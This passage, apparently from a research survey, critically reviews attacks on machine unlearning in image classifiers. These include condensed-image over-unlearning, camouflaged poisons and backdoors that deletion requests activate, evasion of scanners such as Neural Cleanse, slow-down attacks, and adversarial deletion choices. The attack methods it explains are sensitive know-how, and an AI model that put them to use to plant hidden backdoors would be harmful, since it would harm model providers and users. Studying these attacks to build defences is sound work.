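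Poison detectors look for training data that teach a model something harmful. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to some pictures and labels them all as one class, so that the trained model assigns that class to pictures with the pattern. The features of the altered pictures in the trained model tend to lie apart from those of normal ones, and several detectors look for this separation. Others look for predictions that barely change when another picture is laid over the suspect one. Neither kind of detector flags a condensed picture of an airplane, because it has the right label and its features are close to the average airplane's.

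Ma and colleagues ran four such detectors on CIFAR-10. The detectors caught 57.5 to 100 percent of samples from three backdoor attacks but none of the condensed images. A fifth detector, which trains a model on partly randomised labels to expose poisoned samples, also caught none of the condensed images. So condensed images do not resemble backdoors, though they may not resemble photographs either.

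Zhao and Bilen call their CIFAR-10 images "visually recognizable". *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) shows repetitive textures in images that Zhao and Bilen's method produced for CIFAR-100 with one image per class, the same number Ma and colleagues used on that dataset. Yang, Zhu and colleagues write in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) that condensed data do not look real, and they found colour values outside the range of a normal image. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files must clip those values to that range. When Yang and colleagues did this to images from a different condensation method, the accuracy of models trained on them fell from 58 to 44 percent. Ma and colleagues do not discuss whether their attack still works after this step.

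A provider that collects images automatically, as Ma and colleagues assume, might well accept all of this, but a person looking through a contributor's files probably would not. The attacker could make the images more realistic, but Zhao and Bilen warn that forcing synthetic images to look real may make them less efficient as training data, and the attack relies on that efficiency.

### Results with full knowledge of the training data

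The strongest attacker colludes with the model's developer and can condense the whole training set. Ma and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) with a ResNet-18 classifier. In each case the attacker contributed 100 images, about 0.2 percent of the data, and then withdrew them. For comparison, the server also deleted the same share of ordinary images.

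The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, the first- and second-order overwrites of Warnecke and colleagues, and the method of Graves and colleagues that subtracts logged training updates. Ma and colleagues did not let the server repair the model with other users' data. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy in percent after deleting ordinary images, followed by the accuracy after deleting condensed ones.

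| Dataset | Before deletion | Log subtraction | Gradient ascent | First-order overwrite | Second-order overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.0 / 44.3 | 99.1 / 76.1 | 99.0 / 60.2 | 99.1 / 51.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6 | 89.5 / 43.5 | 94.0 / 49.5 | 93.5 / 64.9 | 93.6 / 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 86.0 / 10.3 | 89.4 / 69.8 | 89.3 / 67.4 | 89.6 / 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 47.4 / 3.2 | 63.4 / 41.8 | 63.0 / 35.6 | 64.3 / 42.9 |

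The paper's main claim is that deleting at most 1 percent of the data can reduce accuracy by up to 50 percent. That fits the results for gradient ascent and the two overwrites, where deleting condensed images lowered accuracy by 20 to 47 points more than deleting ordinary ones. Accuracy fell further with log subtraction, to chance level on CIFAR-10. When the server repeated the unlearning for several rounds to be thorough, accuracy typically fell by less than 10 percent for ordinary images and more than 40 percent for condensed ones.

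Ma and colleagues call this over-unlearning, although the request is genuine and their baseline is an ordinary user's request for different images.

Two features of the experiment widen the gap between the damage done by deleting condensed images and by deleting ordinary ones. First, Ma and colleagues tuned each unlearning method on ordinary images, so that it forgot them as thoroughly as possible without much loss of accuracy, and then applied the same settings to the condensed ones. A real server might do the same, since it would have to choose its settings before it met an attacker, but the tuning is partly why deleting ordinary images was harmless. Second, for log subtraction, they kept the condensed images in training batches that contained no other images. In normal training, 100 images would be scattered over many batches, and subtracting those batches would also remove what the model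 had learned from other people's pictures. Deleting ordinary images would then do more damage too, and the gap might shrink.

The attacker does not need to guess the classifier's design. Ma and colleagues made condensed CIFAR-10 images with three network designs and tested each set against models of all three. Accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points with the first-order overwrite and by 31 to 41 points with gradient ascent. The second range is hard to reconcile with the main results, where gradient ascent lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the same dataset and with the same share of images. The tables omit the spread across repeated runs, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain, even though accuracy fell consistently.

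### Results with less knowledge

In a second scenario, the attacker colludes with a few other contributors and knows only part of the training data. With 2 percent of CIFAR-10 (1,000 photographs), condensed images lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points more than ordinary ones under gradient ascent and the two overwrites. With 10 percent, the gap was 18 to 25 points. Log subtraction reduced accuracy to chance in both cases. Knowing more of the data usually helped the attacker, but on Fashion-MNIST the first-order gap was 15 points with 1 percent of the data and 13 points with 5 percent.

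These attackers held pictures of every class. A contributor who has only 400 pictures of airplanes could condense them into a few synthetic ones, but would have no pictures to use for imitating the other nine classes. Ma and colleagues did not test that case.

In the third scenario, the attacker knows none of the other contributors' data and condenses a related public dataset instead. Ma and colleagues condensed MNIST to attack a model trained on MNIST-M. With 200 condensed images, a third of one percent of the training data, the gap was 24 to 29 points for gradient ascent and the overwrites. Doubling that share raised the gap to between 37 and 47 points.

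"No knowledge" understates what this attacker knows. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits placed on backgrounds from natural scenes, so the attacker lacks the training images but has the digits used to make them. The attack was much weaker when the two datasets were separate. Ma and colleagues condensed CIFAR-10 images and added them to a model trained on overlapping classes, such as cats and dogs, from Tiny-ImageNet. Withdrawing the condensed images, at 1 percent of the data, lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points more than withdrawing ordinary images under the same three methods, and by 22 points more under log subtraction. At 2 percent, twice the headline limit, the gap for those three methods was about 7 points. All the Tiny-ImageNet accuracies are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of only 300 images. A gap of about 5 points would then be 16 images, which is weak evidence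 for an attack by a complete outsider.

### Does the model depend on the condensed images?

A control experiment by Ma and colleagues counts against their explanation that the model loses more when it unlearns condensed images because those images carry more information. To show that the images do no harm in training, they trained the same classifiers without them. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 89.72 percent without the images and 89.52 percent with them. On CIFAR-100, it scored 64.11 percent without them and 64.38 percent with them. The images did no harm, but they didn't measurably improve accuracy either, so the model cannot have depended on them for its accuracy.

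This is unsurprising. Ten condensed airplanes are valuable to a network that has no other data, but this model also trained on thousands of real ones, from which it could learn the same things. Yang and colleagues found that condensed images mostly hold what a model learns early in its training on real data. A network trained only on real photographs could recognise 70 to 80 percent of the images made by distribution matching. It stopped improving on them halfway through training but kept improving on real ones.

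Ma and colleagues also trained networks on a single image per class, either real or condensed, and then unlearned those images. With the first-order overwrite on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 27.1 points from 28.2 percent for condensed images and 11.7 points from 13.1 percent for real ones, so both ended near 1 percent. The drop was larger for condensed images because the network had learned more from them. These networks had no other training data to support them, so this case can't explain what happens when 99.8 percent of the data remain.

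The damage therefore probably comes from the approximate update. Condensation gives the synthetic airplane images the same average features as real ones, so an update that raises the model's error on them is likely to raise it on airplanes in general. Since the attacker withdraws images from every class, the whole classifier becomes less accurate. Ma and colleagues nearly give this explanation when they note that condensed images lie near the centre of the data.

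Research on honest deletions supports it. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that every unlearning algorithm it tested did worse when the forget and retain sets were highly entangled, meaning mixed together in the model's internal representation. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that four recent algorithms still had this problem. They forgot their targets on CIFAR-100 but lost noticeable accuracy on the retained data, particularly on the images closest to the deleted ones.

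Such comparisons usually vary the data or the algorithm, and either could affect the outcome for other reasons. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps both fixed and varies the entanglement in the model itself. More entanglement led to more collateral damage. None of these studies used condensed images, so the link to this attack remains an inference. It could be tested by deleting ordinary and condensed images with parameter changes of equal size. If the condensed images still did more damage, the cause would be the direction of the update; otherwise, it would be the size of the server's step.

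### What happens under retraining

If the model provider retrains without the condensed images, it should get a model like those in the control experiment, which were as accurate as before. Ma and colleagues do not present the control as a test of exact unlearning, but in their table comparing attacks they mark their own as not working against exact unlearning, and the control supports this.

The attack appears to have no published replication. In the closest later work, *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker also contributes harmless data in order to withdraw it. The attacker makes near-copies of some images already in the training set, using a network trained to change the pixels as much as possible while keeping the features almost the same. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set and later asks for them to be deleted. Making the copies requires access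 to someone else's data, for example through a public dataset.

When Ye and colleagues deleted 600 near-copies from CIFAR-10 training data by retraining, test accuracy barely changed, from 68.1 to 67.8 percent. Unlearning by relabelling reduced it to 10.4 percent, no better than guessing, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 9.0 percent. The copies may not be the cause, because Ye and colleagues did not delete ordinary images for comparison. Hu and colleagues had relabelled 400 uploads with hardly any loss of accuracy, so perhaps Ye and colleagues' server trained too hard on the wrong labels.

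The model was also easy to repair. In another experiment, the owner relabelled both the copies and the originals it had detected, then trained the model further on the remaining data. Accuracy recovered to 65.6 percent, compared with 69.1 percent initially. Ma and colleagues rule out this repair because it reuses other people's data at every deletion.

Even after an honest owner deleted the copies and retrained the model, Ye and colleagues' attacker could use the model's accuracy on those copies to accuse the owner of never having deleted them. Because the originals were still in the training set, the retrained model recognised 72.2 percent of the deleted copies, compared with 67.8 percent of new images.

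### A request the server cannot easily refuse

Ma and colleagues recommend testing the model after each deletion, which would reveal a 20-point drop at once. They also suggest flagging samples that are unusually hard to unlearn, since condensed images need much larger changes than ordinary ones before the model treats them as unfamiliar.

After rolling back, the server faces the harder problem of how to handle the request. If an upload was altered, the server can argue that the model never trained on those samples, but here the hashes match and the contributor is asking for exactly what the service offers. A synthetic airplane is arguably not personal data, so privacy law may not require its deletion, but a service that promises to remove any contribution on request would still have to comply. It could pass the request to the model provider, which can retrain without the 100 images and lose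 almost no accuracy. The attacker would then have forced the provider to do one training run, or part of one with SISA.

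## The view that an attacker must plan before training: harmful data hidden until a deletion

Retraining defeats the attack that uses condensed images, but another attack, which starts before training, works even when the server retrains perfectly. The attacker contributes poison samples, which would cause the model to make a particular error, and cover samples, which the literature calls "camouflage", to cancel their effect. A model trained on both behaves normally and passes inspection. The attacker then asks the server to delete the cover samples, and the error appears. The request would pass a hash check because it names samples the attacker did contribute.

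*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes a social media platform that uses a classifier to filter out indecent pictures. An attacker wants one such picture of a politician to pass as safe shortly before an election. Ordinary poisoned data would take effect as soon as the model was deployed, and the platform might correct the error long before the vote. A deletion request lets the attacker choose when the poisoned data takes effect.

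### Why exact retraining carries out the attack

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a classifier labels the attacker's target photograph an airplane if its score is above zero and a ship if it is below, and that each group of training images adds a fixed amount to the score.

| Data in the model | Honest images | Poison | Cover | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
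| Everything | +3 | −5 | +5 | +3 | Airplane |
| Cover deleted | +3 | −5 | 0 | −2 | Ship |
| Poison and cover deleted | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | Airplane |

A model retrained without the cover gives the photograph a score of −2, so a server that retrains correctly produces the error the attacker planned. An approximate method might prevent the error if its removal is incomplete. If it removed only 40 percent of the cover's influence, the score would be 3 − 5 + 3 = +1, and the label would still be "airplane".

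Based on the last row, the server could defend itself by deleting all of a contributor's data when they ask it to delete some. The attacker could get around this by contributing the poison and the cover from separate accounts.

Influences do not add up this neatly in a real network, but Di and colleagues show that they cancel exactly in one simple case. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the loss on a sample x with label y is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. If each cover sample is a copy of a poison sample with the opposite label, their losses sum to

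−y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0

This holds whatever the model's parameters are, so the pair has no effect on training. A provider could easily detect this version by looking for identical images with opposite labels.

### The first attack on neural networks

For neural networks, Di and colleagues slightly alter correctly labelled images, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training on the poison images pushes the parameters towards misclassifying the target, and training on the cover images pushes them back. To compute these changes, the attacker needs the network's design and the gradients of a trained model, which they could get from the training data. An ordinary contributor has far less information than this.

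In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker controlled 300 poison images and 300 cover images, each set making up 0.6 percent of the training data, and the server retrained from scratch. Di and colleagues made five attempts on each of six network designs. They report the cover's success rate only for attempts in which the poison worked, so the two rates must be multiplied to get the success rate of the whole attack. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, with four successes on VGG-11, three each on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two on ResNet-34, and one each on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2.

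Di and colleagues argue that low success rates are no real obstacle, because an attacker can test the attack offline and use a version that works. Ten attempts with a 20 percent chance each would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and each run in the experiments used a different target image. Some images may be hard to target no matter how often the attacker tries.

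The attack needed much more data on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class collections of larger images. The attacker altered about 13 percent of the training images, yet the poison worked in only 25 to 50 percent of runs. Overall accuracy also shifted by up to seven points, which could reveal the attack.

On CIFAR-10, testing the model's accuracy after the deletion would reveal almost nothing about the attack. The attack targets one photograph, and even if that photograph were among the 10,000 test images, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

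### How much the attacker has to know

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) uses the same idea to hide a backdoor, which affects every image that carries the attacker's trigger pattern. The cover samples also carry the trigger but have their correct labels. The attacker has only black-box access to the model, and refines the cover samples on a substitute, which is a public network trained on other images and adjusted with auxiliary data for the same task. In the experiments, the auxiliary data were a tenth of the original training set, probably a closer match than most outsiders could find.

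The attacker planted less than 5 percent of the training data. With one common trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 21.9 percent of triggered images before the deletion and on all of them after full retraining. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 93 percent. Three other triggers worked on 9 to 24 percent of images before the deletion and about 90 percent after it. SISA also activated the backdoor, as did two approximate methods. One of these methods needs no retained data, so even a server without the training set could trigger the attack. The attack sometimes failed. One of the triggers reached only 5 percent on a dataset of traffic signs, which Huang, Mao and Zhong attribute to the underlying backdoor method.

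*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) removes the need for a substitute model and auxiliary data. The attacker makes cover samples by adding random noise to their own triggered images and keeping the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, these samples cut the success rates of four triggers from at least 97 percent to between 17 and 19 percent. Alam and colleagues report that deleting the samples restores a high success rate. They treat retraining as the ideal for unlearning, so a server that met this ideal would activate the backdoor.

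But ReVeil needs more data. The attacker contributes five cover samples for every poison sample. The poison samples alone equal 1 to 10 percent of the clean data, depending on the trigger, so the two together equal 6 to 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, the attacker would have to contribute at least 3,000 images and request the deletion of 2,500 of them. A related attack, *BadFU* (2025), also makes its cover samples without access to any model. It targets federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates.

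ReVeil's poison samples have wrong labels, which a careful provider might notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents a version in which every label is correct. To keep the labels correct, the attack goes back to using auxiliary data and a substitute model that closely resembles the victim's.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Data besides the attacker's own | Planted data, relative to the training data |
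|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | Network design and gradients | The training set, if used to obtain gradients | 1.2% on CIFAR-10, about 13% on larger pictures |
| UBA-Inf | Black-box access, with a public substitute | Auxiliary data for the same task | Under 5% |
| ReVeil | None | None | 6–60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Enough to build a similar substitute | Auxiliary data | 4% |

Later papers do not always reflect this change. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), which adapts the approach to networks that learn from graphs, describes existing camouflaged attacks as white-box. That is true of the attack by Di and colleagues but not of UBA-Inf.

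Zhao and colleagues planted about 500 poison and 1,500 cover images in CIFAR-10, then deleted only 250 of the cover images. They tested SISA, gradient ascent (which they call "First-Order") and PUMA, an approximate method that reweights the remaining data to compensate for the deletion. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
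|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 8.9 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| PUMA | 13.7 | 87.0 | 93.4 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.7 | 87.9 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

With the two approximate methods, accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points, which a server would notice if it tested the model. Zhao and colleagues say that deleting the same number of clean samples lowers accuracy about as much, so the drop would not prove an attack. With SISA, accuracy barely changed, so the same test would show little.

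The SISA result is puzzling, though. Exact retraining should give a model trained on the 500 poison images and the 1,250 remaining cover images, or 2.5 cover images for each poison image. Yet in a separate test, a model trained with only two cover images for each poison image responded to the trigger 21.8 percent of the time. Either the 250 deleted images were responsible for nearly all of the hiding, or something else differed between the tests. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, the full-retraining results for UBA-Inf, where the attacker deletes all the cover images, are better evidence.

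### Deleting ordinary data to create a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses no poisoned data. The attacker contributes honest data and later searches simultaneously for a subset of it to delete and a faint trigger that will work on the model after the deletion. The only planning required is to contribute enough data to choose from. In the experiments, the attacker's data made up 10 to 50 percent of the training set.

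With the first-order method on CIFAR-10, an attacker who held a tenth of the data deleted 2.1 percent of the training set. The trigger then worked on 72.3 percent of images, and accuracy fell from 91.0 to 87.1 percent. When an attacker who held half the data deleted 4.1 percent of the training set, the trigger worked on 92.3 percent of images, but accuracy fell to 78.9 percent. With the same number of random deletions and a random trigger, the trigger worked on about 2 percent of images.

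That comparison varies both the deletion and the trigger. Small, calculated changes to an image, like those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, can fool a classifier without any deletion. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how often their calculated trigger fools the model before the deletion, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from unlearning. Zhao and colleagues guard against this problem in their attack by requiring a clean model to classify triggered images correctly.

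The main experiments also assume white-box access and knowledge of the unlearning method. When the attacker guessed the wrong method, the trigger still worked on at least about 70 percent of images. With black-box access, the attacker trained a substitute on the model's answers. Success then ranged from 22 to 65 percent, even though the attacker held 40 percent of the training data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method without poison on three approximate techniques: the first-order update, the second-order update, and Unroll SGD, which estimates and reverses the training steps that used the deleted data. They did not test it with exact retraining. Retraining without 2 percent of the honest data produces another honestly trained model, so there is no obvious reason why the attacker's trigger should work on it.

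Their second method adds the trigger to between 0.5 and 1 percent of the training images without changing any labels. At first, the trigger works on 23 to 37 percent of images. The attacker then strengthens it by deleting some of their other data, which raised the success rate to between 45 and 86 percent. Liu, Wang and colleagues did test this method on SISA, where it worked better than random deletions, but the attacker had to know which shards held their data.

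*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* develops this approach into an attack called UNCLEAN. The attacker adds a faint trigger to pictures from the target class and from a very different class, about 5 percent of the training data in total, and again leaves the labels correct. Because the trigger appears with two labels, the model links it only weakly to either. The attacker then requests deletion of clean pictures from the second class. As the model forgets that class, the link between the trigger and the target class becomes dominant.

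Across four datasets and five approximate unlearning methods, the trigger worked on 27 to 28 percent of images before the deletion and 48 to 94 percent after it. The methods included gradient ascent, random relabelling and boundary unlearning, which erases a whole class. The experiments did not test exact retraining. In several cases the model could no longer recognise any of the forgotten pictures, a much larger effect than a single user's deletion should have.

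The paper reports 83 percent success on a ResNet, against 45 percent for the second method of Liu, Wang and colleagues. But the 45 percent comes from a test in which the attacker used a tenth as much poison and held only a tenth of the training data. With 1 percent poison and half the data, Liu, Wang and colleagues reached 86 percent.

Zhao and colleagues raise a more basic objection to UNCLEAN, which deletes the clean originals of pictures that the attacker submitted with a trigger. If only the triggered copies were used in training, the originals match no training record, and a server that checks hashes would refuse the request. When Zhao and colleagues limited the deletions to data actually used in training, the trigger's success rate rose only from 21 to 39 percent under gradient ascent. Under SISA it rose from 16 to 77 percent, which suggests that the attack can also work when the server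 unlearns by retraining.

### Making deletion expensive

The attacks so far change what the model predicts. The slow-down attack, which Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld introduced in *Hard to Forget* (2021), instead uses planted data to make deletion expensive. Their target is a certified unlearning method for linear models such as logistic regression. For each deletion, the operator makes a fast approximate update and keeps a running upper limit, β, on the accumulated error:

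β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

Here X holds the features of the remaining data, Δθ is the change that the deletion makes to the parameters, and γ is a constant that depends on the loss. When β passes a threshold, the operator can no longer guarantee that the result resembles retraining and has to retrain in full, which takes about a thousand times as long as a fast update. The attacker alters their data slightly before contributing it, so that each deletion changes the parameters by a large amount and β passes the threshold sooner.

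For a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the operator could process 132 ordinary deletions before having to retrain, but only about eight deletions of planted data. At that rate, 500 deletions of planted data would force about 55 retrainings instead of about four. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed almost the same. The attack ends once all the planted data have been deleted.

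Some later descriptions of this attack are inaccurate. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains the forced retraining correctly but says the attack aims to destroy the model's "availability". Marchant and colleagues use that word for attacks that damage accuracy, and say explicitly that theirs does not aim to. Hu and colleagues wrote that the attack required the training set and the model's parameters, but Marchant and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the type of model and had neither. This attacker used substitute data from the same source and did about as well. On the full set of ten digits, the operator processed 19.0 deletions between retrainings, compared with 18.5 when the attacker had full access.

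The attack works only if the amount of computation the server does depends on the data being deleted. A method that always takes a fixed number of steps is immune, although Marchant and colleagues warn that planted data might then prevent proper deletion. A server that retrains for every request is also immune, but only because it already does the full computation each time. An operator can also use stronger regularisation, which keeps the parameters small and makes the model less sensitive to individual samples. In one test, this raised the number of planted samples that could be deleted between retrainings from 8 to 512, but lowered accuracy from about 95 to 92 percent.

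### Screening before the model goes into service

A model provider could try to find the planted data before training. This should work against crude poison, which Ma and colleagues could detect even when there was little of it. Subtler attacks are harder to detect. Di and colleagues report that their poison and cover images have similar features, so a filter that looks for unusual features would not remove them. They also acknowledge that other researchers have found defences against the poisoning technique they borrowed, and these might stop their attack too. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran two detectors on their poisoned training data, and the attack still had a high success rate.

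An operator who finds only some of the poisoned samples may not be able to remove the poison's effect by retraining without them. In *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024), such retraining removed just 41 percent of the effect, because the new model learned the same trigger from the remaining poisoned samples. An unlearning method designed for this situation removed 94 percent.

The provider can also scan the trained model. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures to one class. Huang, Mao and Zhong found that it usually missed the backdoor when the trigger worked on fewer than 30 percent of images. The cover had to be strong enough to hide the backdoor. With 200 cover samples, the scanner missed a backdoor made from 600 poison samples but caught one made from 1,000. Alam and colleagues report that ReVeil evades Neural Cleanse and two other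 detectors. Neural Cleanse never identified UNCLEAN's target class either.

Repairing the model without first finding the trigger has had mixed results. I-BAU, a defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, reduced UNCLEAN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93 to 59 percent. Zhao and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, after the deletion had released their backdoor. Pruning weakened the backdoor only when it also badly damaged the model's accuracy.

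A provider that scans only before release tests the model while the trigger is suppressed. If it scanned again after each deletion, it would be looking for a trigger that now works on most images. Rescanning would not help against the attack by Di and colleagues, which has no trigger and affects a single photograph.

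## The view that genuine deletions do limited harm unless the requester knows a great deal

Most of the attacks so far need an altered upload or data prepared before training. A contributor with only ordinary data, whose server refuses altered copies, can still choose which genuine samples to withdraw and in what order. By definition, such a request cannot cause over-unlearning, so a fair test compares it with the same number of deletions chosen at random.

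Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, compare carefully chosen deletions with random ones. Researchers often test unlearning methods on random deletions, but real people would have reasons for withdrawing their data, some of which could be hostile. The results mostly support the view that genuine deletions do limited harm. If the server retrains properly, carefully chosen deletions do little more harm than random ones, unless the requester can see the rest of the training data.

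### What the requester can see

Cianfarani and Cohen let the requester make up to k deletions and measure the damage as the rise in the model's error rate after the last one. They classify requesters by the information each can use.

An adaptive requester sees each updated model before choosing the next deletion. Suppose Alice tries a new language model, finds nothing about herself, and leaves her data in. Weeks later, after several other people have had their data deleted, the model starts outputting her personal details, and she asks for their removal. A nonadaptive requester chooses all the deletions after seeing only the initial model. Requests would be nonadaptive if a company collected them all before publishing its final model, because nobody could react to anyone else's deletion.

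A collective requester can use the whole training set when deciding on deletions. The paper's example is a guild of romance authors who vote on whether to withdraw all their novels. Individual requesters know only their own sample and the model, like patients in a medical study who do not know one another's names. Formally, every person applies the same scoring rule to their own sample, and the person with the highest score deletes first.

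The names "collective" and "individual" can mislead. One attacker with a stolen copy of the training set counts as collective, and an "individual" requester may stand for thousands of strangers who happen to follow the same rule. Both also have access to the model's parameters, which is far more than black-box access. A real contributor would usually be weaker than either, since they could delete only their own samples.

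### A model that memorises its data

To calculate the damage exactly, Cianfarani and Cohen use a very simple learning task. The population consists of groups. Group i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, and all its members have the same label, 0 or 1, as if someone had tossed a coin for each group. The training set contains nᵢ copies of group i, where nᵢ varies by chance around its expected value (it follows a Poisson distribution). One group's label reveals nothing about another's, so no learner can do better than to memorise the labels it has seen and guess the rest. Half the guesses are wrong, which gives an error rate of

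error = ½ · Σ pᵢ, summed over the groups missing from the training set

The server retrains after each deletion. If a group has 100 copies, deleting 99 of them does not change the error, because the model can still memorise the label from the remaining copy. Deleting that last copy raises the error by pᵢ/2.

Finding the best attack is therefore a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each group is an item with value pᵢ, its weight is the number of copies the requester must delete, and the capacity is k. A collective requester knows the weights and can find the best set given unlimited computing time. An individual requester knows how common each group is in the population but not how many copies of it the training set contains.

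The formula also gives a rough estimate of the harm. If N is the expected size of the training set, group i has about N·pᵢ copies, so a requester who deletes whole groups raises the error by about 1/(2N) per deletion. Withdrawing 1 percent of the data this way would add about half a percentage point to the error. Knowing the training set helps the requester because some groups are rarer in it than in the population, and removing those groups takes fewer deletions for the same increase in error.

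Suppose two groups each make up half of the population, and the budget is N/2 deletions. In a large training set, each group has a 50 percent chance of being small enough to delete completely, and the budget almost never covers both. If one group is deleted completely, the model has to guess on half the population and gets a quarter of all cases wrong. The collective requester deletes the smaller group and fails only when both are too large, while the individual requester has to choose a group without knowing which is smaller.

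| Requester | Chance of deleting a whole group | Expected rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | 3/4 | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 |
| Individual | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |

Knowing the data thus multiplies the damage by 1.5. The ratio is the same if both requesters are adaptive. An individual requester who has begun deleting one group never improves their chances by switching to the other halfway, so watching the model doesn't help.

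The ratio is, however, a poor guide to the size of the damage. Both requesters delete half of the expected training set. If the budget were slightly smaller, so that each group fitted only one time in ten, the expected damage would fall to 4.75 percentage points with knowledge of the data and 2.5 without it, but the ratio would rise to 1.9. With ten equal groups and the same one-in-ten chance for each, the damage would be about 3.3 points with knowledge and 0.5 without it, a ratio of 6.5. Cianfarani and Cohen prove only that the ratio can be at least 1.5 and do not establish an upper limit. These variations suggest that seeing the training set can multiply the damage by much more than 1.5, even when the total damage is small.

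An individual requester can gain a little by adapting. In the best example the paper gives, two groups each make up about 41 percent of the population and a third makes up 18 percent. The training set has 50 samples on average, and the budget is 40. A requester who starts with a large group learns its size in the process, because the model's accuracy drops when the group's last copy is deleted. If the group was smaller than expected, enough of the budget may remain for the other large group. If it was bigger, the small group is the safer choice. The best adaptive strategy does 1.064 times as much damage as the best fixed order. Cianfarani and Cohen found the example by a computer search over a restricted set of strategies, so the true gap may be larger. However, even the 6 percent advantage requires a budget equal to four fifths of the expected training set.

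A collective requester gains nothing from being adaptive if the server retrains. The final model depends only on which samples remain, so the requester can choose the best k samples to delete at the start, and the models in between add no useful information. The proof covers any dataset and any learning method, but it assumes that the requester can find the best set, however long the search takes.

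### Withdrawing 9,000 photographs

Cianfarani and Cohen then tried several requesters on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each requester withdrew 9,000 images in batches of 1,000, and the server retrained after every batch. Nobody could search for the best 9,000 directly, since the number of possible choices has about 7,000 digits. Instead, the strongest requesters ranked the images by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result:

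φⱼ = (1/n) · Σ [ h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

In the formula, n is the number of images, S runs over every set of the other images, and h(S) is the test accuracy of a model trained on S. The square bracket is the accuracy that image j adds to S. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets the same size as S, so the formula averages the gain over all sets of each size and then over all sizes. Computing this for a neural network would mean training it on every subset. Cianfarani and Cohen used a classifier in place of the network, for which the exact values are easy to compute. It labels each image according to the ten training images closest to it in the network's last layer.

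The original model scored about 88 percent.

| Requester | How it chose | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 83.2% |
| Shapley | Highest value first, scored once on the whole training set | 81.6% |
| Adaptive Shapley | The same, but rescored on the remaining images after each batch | 62.7% |

The model lost about five points when 36 percent of the training data was deleted at random, and only 1.6 more when the requester chose the images from a single ranking. Cianfarani and Cohen suspect that the stand-in weakened the ranking, because earlier work on valuing data found a larger difference. Two simpler requesters came close to these results. One withdrew the images that the model classified most confidently, and the other withdrew those that a membership inference attack could detect most easily. Neither did noticeably better when it rescored the images after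 each batch.

The individual version of the Shapley requester did worse than random deletion. It scored each image against a separate set of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of the real training set. Cianfarani and Cohen call the result odd and attribute it to a noisy estimate, since each score used only one reference set. They say earlier research suggests such a requester should beat random deletion in at least some settings.

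The experiment does not prove that a harmful requester needs the training set. Under the paper's definitions, an individual's score may depend on the label of their own picture. If everyone whose picture shows a cat, a dog or a ship asked to have it deleted, about 7,500 images would be removed, fewer than the budget allows. The retrained model would have no examples of those three classes, so its accuracy could not exceed 70 percent. If it stayed as accurate as before on the other seven classes, its overall accuracy would be about 62 percent. The damage would match that of the adaptive Shapley requester, but nobody would need to see anyone else's data. Cianfarani and Cohen did not test this rule, although they remark that unlearning a whole class would probably do much more harm than random deletions. The rule works only if the people who follow it hold nearly every picture of three classes.

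The results also depended on the unlearning method. When the server used a version of random relabelling that also trains on the retained images, the results were similar to those under retraining. The server also ran SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to behave like the original except on the forget set. With both methods, accuracy rose after the first batch, probably because of the extra training. Under SCRUB it then fell slightly or not at all. The ordinary Shapley requester seemed to do no damage even after 9,000 deletions, and the adaptive one did only a little more after about 3,000.

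Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requesters better than others. A less comforting explanation is that SCRUB left much of the deleted data's influence in place. A model retrained from scratch on the remaining 16,000 images loses accuracy, so an unlearned model that loses none does not match the retrained one. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish resistance from incomplete forgetting.

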